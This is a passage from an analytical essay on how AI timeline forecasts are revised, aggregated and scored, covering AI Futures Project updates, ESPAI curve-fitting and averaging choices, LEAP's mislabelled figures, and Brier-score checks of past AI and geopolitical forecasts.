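Some forecasters explain each change of mind in public, so readers can judge whether the reasons justify it. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published several such revisions in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

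In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. The forecasters' dates became only slightly earlier. They also clarified what they were forecasting. Until then, they had been answering different questions even though they worked on the same model, because some of them allowed for a possible slowdown in AI development and others assumed it would go as fast as technically feasible.

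The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November a probability below 4%.

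All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is reached when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November dates are for a different milestone from the automated coder, so they don't continue that series.

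This revision looks much more like learning than occasion noise, because the forecasters named the evidence behind it and their earlier forecasts show how much that evidence should have surprised them. That doesn't show that the new dates are closer to the truth. The dates also still depend a good deal on the choice of method. Simple extrapolations put the milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028, while one version of their full model gave a median of February 2027.

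The METR report was the largest single influence on the authors' revision, so their agreement does not count as several independent confirmations. If METR overestimated the speed-up, the authors' dates are probably all too early. The same applies to other forecasters who changed their minds that month. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to the report, including new predictions from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and objections from many sceptics.

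Published forecasts can also change without new evidence. In the online discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a forecaster compared their own dates with those of Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, then corrected the comparison after thinking more carefully. The forecaster added that their own views "aren't that stable on reflection". This is only one person, but someone who follows AI timelines closely enough to compare several milestones should be among the least likely to make up dates on the spot.

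### A retest within days

To isolate occasion noise, a survey team would have to ask the same people the same question again before they have learned much. About a week seems a reasonable gap, since after an hour people would remember their answers and might repeat them to seem consistent, and after several months they would have learned too much. The team should not announce the repetition or show people their earlier answers, and should mix the question in with others. Afterwards, it could ask participants whether they remembered their first answer or had seen important news about AI since giving it.

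LEAP could combine such a retest with its nine-month comparison. If the changes over one week had a standard deviation of 0.6 levels, their variance would be 0.36, and nearly all of that would be noise. Subtracting it from the nine-month variance of 0.81 would leave 0.45 for differences in learning. Noise would then account for a little under half of the individual movement.

With 100 participants, the team could estimate the size of the noise to within about 15%. Experts receive about $167 for a LEAP survey of five or six questions, so repeating one question with 100 of them would cost around $3,000 at that rate. Participants should start in different weeks so that the researchers can detect news that shifts everyone's answers at once.

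A retest would also be a useful control for any survey that gives the same people both ESPAI formats. Unless a second random group answers twice in one format, the ordinary variation in a person's answers from one occasion to the next will look like inconsistency between the formats.

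## How analysts turn answers into a headline year

Analysts calculated the 2023 ESPAI's date of 2047 for HLMI from about 1,700 people's answers. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves, as Grace and colleagues had done for the 2016 survey. Adamczewski redid the analysis with new code and varied its steps to see which ones affect the result.

### One response, from three points to a curve

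Suppose a respondent gives the median answers of the fixed-probabilities group: a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. To find her probability for any other year, the analysts need a complete curve. They use the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

The scale, θ, stretches the curve over more or fewer years. The shape, k, controls how slowly it starts, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. With k = 1, the chance of arrival is nearly the same every year, as it was for the invented respondent at the start. A program searches for the k and θ that minimize the sum of squared differences between the respondent's probabilities and the curve's.

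For this respondent, k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years fit her answers well. The curve gives 10%, 50% and 88% at her three dates, and 58% for 2047, which was 24 years after the survey. The analysts read off each respondent's probability for 2047 in the same way and average the results. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the published median.

Her answers happen to suit a gamma curve. In general, a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit two points exactly, but not three. Suppose a colleague answers 10, 20 and 150 years. A gamma curve passes through his first two points only if k is about 4.5 and θ is about 4.8 years, and that curve reaches 90% after 35 years, not the 150 he gave.

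The program is unlikely to pick a curve that misses all three points slightly, because it minimizes squared error. A curve that matches his first two points and gives nearly 100% at 150 years has a total error of only 0.1², or 0.01. Adamczewski found real cases like this. In one, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That adds no more squared error than changing 50% to 60%, but it cuts the respondent's chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000.

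He informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He recommends measuring error with log loss instead, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily. He also tried flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. Neither change moved the aggregate much.

The effect is small partly because most of the fits were acceptable. When the gamma curve fit a point badly, it was always the 10% or 90% point, never the 50% point. And when probabilities are averaged, a curve that gives 99.98% instead of 90% adds only about ten percentage points to one person's value for that year. Even so, Adamczewski writes that he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

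### Combining probabilities

Analysts can combine people's curves by averaging either their probabilities for each year or their years for each probability. Averaging years doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. When people were asked how many years it would be until there was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the mean answer was 1,310 and the median was 20.

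Analysts can average probabilities in more than one way. The ESPAI team uses the ordinary arithmetic mean. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to differences between very small probabilities. To calculate it for two people, an analyst turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the two odds, takes the square root and turns the result back into a probability. For 1% and 10%, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9. The square root of their product is about 0.034, which is a probability of 3.2%.

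| Two forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

The first forecaster's probability falls tenfold between the two rows. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, while the geometric mean falls by about two thirds. The geometric mean is better if the forecaster can tell 0.1% from 1%. The experiments on small probabilities give little reason to think that most survey respondents can, so the arithmetic mean's insensitivity may be an advantage here.

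The geometric mean also fails in practice because many ESPAI respondents answer 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the combined probability 0% whatever the other answers are, and a 0% and a 100% together leave it undefined. Analysts can avoid this by replacing extreme answers with less extreme ones, for example by treating everything below 1% as 1%, but then the result depends heavily on the cutoff. Adamczewski found that the arithmetic mean roughly matches a geometric mean with cutoffs at 10% and 90%. He considers such cutoffs severe, since the survey includes questions about people's 10% and 90% dates.

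### Mean or median

Adamczewski instead uses the median, which gives the same curve whether he takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. If half of the respondents give at least a 50% chance by 2060, then 2060 is the median year for a 50% chance, and 50% is the median probability for 2060.

But the median leaves out most of the disagreement between experts, which the mean includes as uncertainty. If 100 experts were each certain of a different year from 2030 to 2129, the mean curve would rise by one percentage point a year for a century. The median curve would stay at 0% until about 2080 and then jump to 100%, as though the group were certain of the date.

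The FAOL answers look a bit like this example. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of people with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near one. For every milestone he plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, which makes the median look more confident.

His preferred date for automation reflects both this change and his pooling of the HLMI and FAOL answers. The table helps to separate the two changes, though its third row is a rough calculation. With equal weights, the mean curve for the pooled answers lies halfway between the HLMI and FAOL curves, so one can estimate its dates by drawing straight lines between the known points on those two curves.

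| Answers and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, mean (rough) | about 2037 | just before 2080 | well after 2110 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 date for full automation of labor (FAOL) comes from Adamczewski's rerun of the original method; the published figure is 2116. Pooling accounts for the move from 2047 to the 2070s, since the pooled mean would reach 50% shortly before 2080. Using the median instead of the mean mainly affects the 20% and 80% dates. It makes the 20% date about a decade later and brings the 80% date forward to 2103, when the pooled mean would still be below 65%.

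Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and he considers the mean a reasonable option. For someone planning for early or late arrival, the choice between median and mean matters more than any detail of the curve fitting.

### Sampling error and spread of opinion

The narrow band around the average curve in the published ESPAI charts is a 95% confidence interval. It indicates how much the average might change if the team had happened to survey different researchers. The analysts estimate it by drawing many random samples from the actual respondents and recalculating the average each time.

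A large survey can have a narrow confidence interval around its average even when its respondents disagree widely. In the fixed-years format, 837 people gave a probability of HLMI within 20 years, and the middle 70% of their answers ran from 4% to 75%. If the standard deviation was around 30 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average extends only about 2 points either way (1.96 × 30/√837). Grace and colleagues point out that the confidence band narrowed in 2023 because the sample was larger, not because researchers' forecasts had converged.

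Adamczewski therefore shades the area that contains the middle half of individual curves. In the pooled answers, the median chance of automation by 2048 is 20%, and the middle half of experts range from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the middle half range from 25% to 100%. An area containing 95% of the curves would cover almost the whole chart.

Part of the range from 1% to 60% comes from the differences in wording and format rather than from disagreement between people, so two experts at opposite ends may disagree less than they appear to. Still, showing the range is the change Adamczewski is most confident in, and it is hard to argue against.

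### One date or two

More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question. To pool the answers, Adamczewski resamples those to the FAOL question until both questions count equally. He argues that the two definitions describe nearly the same thing and that readers will remember only one date. If analysts publish two, readers can pick the one that suits them.

He has some evidence that they do. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, and seven of them reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, 2047, and one also gave the FAOL date, 2116. Seven articles are not many, and their authors may simply have taken the first date in the abstract.

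The main objection is that there may be no single opinion to summarise. If replacing "tasks" with "occupations" moves the date by 69 years, an average of the two may not describe what anyone thinks. Adamczewski accepts that purists could take this view, but replies that they would also have to reject combining the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which the ESPAI team has always done.

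That reply is only partly convincing. The two formats ask about the same event in the same words, so their average is at least an estimate of a single event. But HLMI and FAOL have different definitions, and the questions come with different instructions. If they are different events, the pooled date is not a forecast of either. Connacher Murphy of the LEAP team has called it reasonable to dispute that the two are equivalent.

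Weighting the two questions equally is also a choice. If each respondent counted once, HLMI would get about 69% of the weight, and the rough pooled mean from the table would reach 50% about a decade sooner. The pooled date of 2073 falls in the wide gap between the two questions' own dates, and reporting both dates tells readers more. For anyone who insists on a short summary, Adamczewski suggests giving two points instead of one, a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance that it will be by 2103.

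Publishing both dates helps only if readers know what each one means. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues give both but write that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". That contradicts the survey's instruction to respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Elsewhere, they compare FAOL with an older survey's definition of HLMI, which only requires machines to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human.

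Together, these descriptions make the 69-year gap look natural because they compare a lower standard of capability with full economic change. A policymaker could wrongly conclude that AI researchers expect society to have seven decades to adjust after human-level AI arrives. Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may also have taken FAOL to require adoption, despite the wording. If so, the date mixes two interpretations in unknown proportions and still isn't a forecast of deployment.

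### A share of the panel, reported as a probability

The LEAP team made a different kind of reporting error by mislabeling figures it had calculated correctly. The white paper and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), both reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. Those figures were the experts' average predictions of what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030.

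Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025) compared this to an election forecast. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 70% or 90% rather than 55%.

The 36% in titotal's example is one of several answers a perfectly rational panelist could give. The table compares it with others for someone who believes rapid progress has a 23% chance, using figures close to titotal's.

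| What she estimates | Her assumption about the panel | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | none needed | 23% |
| Chance that the panel's top choice is "rapid" | it is wrong 10% of the time either way | 28% |
| Chance that the panel's top choice is "rapid" | it leans towards "rapid" | 36% |
| Share choosing "rapid", scored by squared error | 86% choose it if progress is rapid, 20% if not | 35% |
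| Share choosing "rapid", scored by absolute error | the same | 20% |

The last two rows differ because of the scoring rule. Under squared error, her best answer is the average of the possible shares, 0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. Under absolute error, it is the median, which is 20% because she thinks progress probably won't be rapid. LEAP used squared error, but probably few panelists did this calculation during the survey.

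The same arithmetic shows that the reported 23% is consistent with very different beliefs among the experts. If a panelist answers 23% and makes the assumptions in the fourth row, her probability of rapid progress is about 5%. If she expects 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" when it is true and 5% when it isn't, her probability is 20%. If she misread the question, as at least one superforecaster did, her probability may be exactly 23%.

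Murphy first defended presenting the shares as probabilities, as long as the text made clear that they referred to the best-matching scenario. By early December, after further discussion with titotal, the institute had changed both the white paper and the announcement. The white paper now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

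The institute still defended the question, partly because it needed something it could score. Ezra Karger also argued that asking about the panel separates a forecaster's own views from those of her peers. For example, a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast what the others will say. But titotal replied that one number can't separate the two. A panelist who answers 50% may think that rapid progress has a 50% chance and that the panel will recognise whether it happened, or that the panel will choose at random.

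Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report, because each of its five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. That is a fair defence of the report as a whole, and titotal agreed that the other results stand. But the affected question was the one closest to what most readers want to know, and the announcement featured its result prominently. titotal proposes asking directly for the probability of rapid progress, then asking a second question that the institute can score.

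### Was the slowest scenario too fast?

Bouchard's original complaint was about the scenarios, and the correction doesn't address it. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists had no option for less progress. Bouchard argued that such an ambitious minimum could anchor answers towards faster progress. To show that this minimum was ambitious, Bouchard noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

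Murphy replied that panelists had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, pointed out that the experts gave the slow scenario only 28%, which suggests that they didn't find it implausibly fast. Bouchard answered that the experts could have given the same answer if the scenarios had influenced them. Measuring the effect of the wording would require more than one version of the question.

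Bouchard is right about the logic, and a simple test would be to show a random half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI barely improves. Murphy wrote that LEAP is running experiments on framing, though he did not say whether they include this one. The claim that the scenario was too ambitious has held up less well for software than for robots. As Sarma and colleagues report, in December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the software tasks that take people nearly five hours, and newer models have gone well beyond that.

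## Forecasts checked against what happened

Nobody can score a forecast of HLMI yet. But surveys have also asked about narrower, nearer-term events, such as benchmark results and company revenue, and the dates for many of those forecasts have passed.

### How to score a probability

The Brier score, used above for geopolitical forecasts, is the average of (f − x)² over many questions, where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

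*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) splits the average score into calibration and refinement. Calibration is the squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Refinement measures how well the forecaster separated events that happened from those that didn't. Lower scores are better on both.

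| Forecasts | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 60% for five events, including the three that happen, and 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 90% for the same five and 10% for the rest | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. The third makes this distinction as well as the second does, but is overconfident.

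A single event can favour one forecaster over another, though it can't refute a probability between 0% and 100%. If one gave the event a 60% chance and the other gave it 10%, its happening favours the first by a factor of six. A few more such events would settle the matter, provided they were independent.

Questions about AI are rarely independent, because many of them depend on how fast AI improves in general. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 30% chance of beating each of ten benchmarks by 2028, and it beats all ten. If the benchmarks were independent, the chance of this was 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, and her forecasts would look badly wrong. If all ten depend only on whether progress is fast, the chance was 30%, and the ten misses should count as one ordinary miss.

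If the outcomes of *n* questions have an average correlation of r, the questions are worth roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. So 32 questions are worth about four independent ones if r is 0.2, and about two if r is 0.5. Nobody knows the right value for AI, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that results on several well-known benchmarks are closely correlated, perhaps because they measure the same underlying capability.

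Questions about the use of AI may add more independent evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster says that AI's capabilities grow faster than people put them to use; self-driving cars, for example, have to win approval city by city.

### The milestones from 2016

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 ESPAI forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, using the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format. In the survey, a task counted as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year of choosing to. He therefore compared the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey with what labs had publicly achieved a year after that, by February 2023.

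He judged that AI could do 10 of the 32 tasks, though he thought anything from 7 to 15 was defensible. The Brier score had already changed from 0.19 to 0.21 after readers objected to two of the verdicts. The experts' answers implied that about nine tasks would be feasible, so the experts were nearly right about the overall pace.

The respondents had given only the number of years at which they would put the probability at 10%, 50% and 90%, so Levermore had to estimate their probabilities for 5.5 years. He rounded down to the last level reached. For writing good Python code, the median answers were 3 years for 10% and 10 years for 50%, so he counted the forecast as 10%. A straight line between the two points would give 24%.

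He published the median answers, so anyone can redo the calculation with straight lines. Doing so hardly changes the experts' score, but it does change the comparison with earlier and later forecasts.

| Forecasts | Score with rounding | Score with straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Every milestone 1.5 times as far away | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Every milestone 1.5 times closer | 0.29 | 0.25 |

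Levermore concluded that the experts would have done worse with faster or slower forecasts. This conclusion still holds with straight lines, but the experts' advantage over the slower forecasts shrinks from 0.06 to about 0.015. With only 32 related tasks, such a small difference can't rule out that the experts' dates were generally too early.

The experts were not very good at telling which tasks would come first. They would have scored the same 0.22 if they had given every task their average probability, about 29%. AI could do four of the eight tasks to which they gave at least a 50% chance, and six of the other 24. Levermore saw more skill because the score worsened to 0.31 when he randomly reassigned the dates among the tasks. But that was a single random draw, and with his rounding the average over all reassignments is about 0.27.

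His analysis can't show which question format is more accurate. He left out the fixed-years answers because their shortest horizon, ten years, didn't end until mid-2026. Analysts can now compare the formats on the 15 tasks for which the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance within exactly ten years.

His verdicts already allow two of those comparisons. The fixed-years group gave less than 50% for transcribing speech and for explaining game play, and he judged that AI could do both by 2023, so the fixed-probabilities answers were better. For writing a top-forty song, the fixed-years group gave 27.5%. If that was feasible by mid-2026, their answer scores 0.53, which is worse than the other group's 0.25. If it wasn't, their answer scores 0.08, which is better. The comparison won't mean much until someone has judged all 15 tasks.

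### XPT's questions about AI

XPT participants made their forecasts in 2022, and by mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four concerned AI performance. Three of these used the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The institute reported the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

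| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities makes the outcomes about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If all four reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, the figure is closer to 2.5, the ratio between the two groups' average probabilities.

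Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology, where both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, but the pattern would be consistent with specialists tending to expect fast progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field does move fast.

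Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

### Hits and misses since 2025

Forecasts of AI benchmarks have not always been too low. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest that asked them to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Most were early in their careers and followed AI closely, and half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

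| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
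| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, particularly since FrontierMath scores had to rise twentyfold. But OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which helped some forecasters. The model had already scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified.

Revenue was the largest miss, partly because the question gave an outdated starting figure. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, $4.7 billion, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue actually grew by a factor of nearly five.

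Accurate benchmark forecasts for 2025 are weak evidence about when HLMI will arrive, because people who expected it after 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it sooner. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that one might naively conclude that HLMI is on track for 2030, since forecasters who expected it around then were about right on benchmarks. But forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still give HLMI dates decades apart, because they disagree about how much those scores have to do with replacing human workers.

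LEAP's experts greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at programming. In a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, their median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

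The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the announcement pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each and three different ones in total. The problem set also changes over time, and the institute counts the best score on any version, so a lucky result on an easy version stays on the record. Someone forecasting a typical score would have been too low even with a perfect understanding of AI. Still, the score rose within weeks by as much as had been expected in five years, and luck is unlikely to explain all of that.

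In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its LEAP survey to predict the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Mythos preview's result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, published three days before the survey closed, was already above the public's median. The record cannot fall, and an improvement of about 10% by the end of December would put it above the experts' median too.

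The experts' answers are hard to reconcile with each other. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months, and at that rate AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Yet the median expert gave 2030 as the year by which eight hours had a 50% chance, and the median superforecaster gave 2028. Perhaps many experts expected progress to slow sharply in 2027, or perhaps they followed the recent trend when asked about December and thought "a few years" when asked for a date.

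### One mathematical breakthrough, three scores

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP asked its panel for the probability that AI would solve another, or "substantially assist" in solving it, by 2040. The median expert answered 60%, the figure Murphy and colleagues highlighted. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

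AI reached the milestone about a year after the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations describing fluid flow can break down (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model (Euronews, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time*, 2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and that the Lean community certified it the next day.

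The experts had also given probabilities for 2027 and 2030, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists, so this is not a verdict on the 60% alone. The last column of the table shows the scores if the 2026 proofs do not count by the relevant date.

| Deadline | Median expert | Brier score if the proofs count | Brier score if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
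| 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

All three probabilities lie on one curve, so the same belief can look accurate or very inaccurate depending on which date the analyst picks. The outcome doesn't refute even the 10% forecast, because one in ten events with such a forecast should happen that early. The second proof adds little evidence, since it came from the same jump in AI's mathematical ability as the first.

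The outcome also depends on what counts as success. Under the prize rules, at least two years must pass between a solution's publication and the award. Many of the panelists with low forecasts argued that this made success by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became. Others gave low numbers because they took "substantially assist" to require a contribution that people could hardly have made without AI.

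Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asks a stricter question, which requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof probably fails the first condition, because Alpöge worked on it with Claude for months. When any other proof meets the second condition will depend partly on a journal's schedule.

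### Wrong beliefs and badly expressed ones

Suppose two panelists both gave the Millennium question 10% for 2027. One believed, as an expert wrote in the survey, that AI could not do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". The other expected a proof within a year but thought it wouldn't count until the prize committee had acted. Only the second was right about AI, but both get the same Brier score. Anyone who used such scores to weight experts would treat the two as equally knowledgeable.

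Researchers can sometimes tell such people apart by reading LEAP's written rationales. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI used rationales to check whether forecasters had confused annualised revenue, which scales up a recent period to a full year, with total revenue for 2025. Of 33 rationales, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the year's total, while the other 22 were too vague to tell. That makes a widespread misreading unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

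Scoring the two ESPAI formats against events won't necessarily show which one better captures researchers' beliefs. The 2023 fixed-years group gave HLMI a median chance of 30% within 20 years, while the fixed-probabilities group's answers implied 50%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.49 and 0.25 if HLMI arrives by 2043, and 0.09 and 0.25 if it doesn't. Because the groups held much the same mix of beliefs, the winning format may have only pushed answers in the direction that events took. If researchers underestimate AI progress, a format that makes their dates earlier than they believe will improve their scores while misrepresenting what they think.

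### Does accuracy carry over to the long run?

The forecasts scored so far covered at most about six years, while survey respondents place HLMI decades away. Evidence on longer forecasts is scarce, partly because old predictions are often hard to score, as discussed in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*.

Tetlock and colleagues had something rare: old forecasts that were precise. In 1988 and 1997, they had asked people for the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022, they could score all the answers.

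| Topic | Share that changed within 25 years | Experts' Brier score | Other forecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 12% | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 23% | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Experts on nuclear proliferation were more accurate than other forecasters and than a rule that gave every country the average rate of change. Experts on borders had no advantage over other forecasters, and errors about borders grew about 2.5 times as fast with the time horizon as errors about proliferation. This is some evidence that where specialists have an advantage in the short run, forecasts are also more accurate in the long run. But the comparison covers only two topics and few forecasters, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

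The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and for which history offers some guide. AI progress is fast, and HLMI has no precedent. The good result for nuclear proliferation shows that long-range forecasting is sometimes possible, but it gives little reason to expect it to work for AI timelines.

Some of the long-range errors may have come from turning beliefs into numbers. If a country has a 10% chance of going nuclear in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people who gave 10% or more for five years gave lower chances for the longer periods than this formula implies. The answer scale also had steps of 10 percentage points, and the researchers told people to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero, including those from people who meant 4%.

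The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, which is closer to the questions about AI catastrophe. Proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, against 13% for the others. No nuclear weapons were used, so the experts scored better. If they had been used by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better. People who give a catastrophe a low probability will score better than those who give it a higher one for as long as it doesn't happen.

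The experts' better record didn't help in choosing between the two groups' forecasts for the following decades, because those forecasts were almost the same. The experts gave nuclear war a 29% chance within 50 years and 40% within 100, and the other group gave it 30% and 42%.

XPT offers a more direct test for AI, because the same people made short-range forecasts and estimated the risk of extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of every long-term risk it examined, so accuracy gives little reason to trust the higher or lower estimates more. The next large batch of XPT questions comes due in 2030, when researchers can check whether the people who were most accurate after three years are still the most accurate after eight. One of those questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom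 will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

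## Trials of structured elicitation methods

A better survey procedure might help experts notice what they have overlooked and report what they believe, though it can't correct a mistaken belief about AI. Analysts in fields such as ecology, energy and volcanology use formal protocols for questioning experts, known as structured elicitation. Researchers have tested some of the steps in these protocols on questions whose answers soon became known.

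### What a protocol adds to a questionnaire

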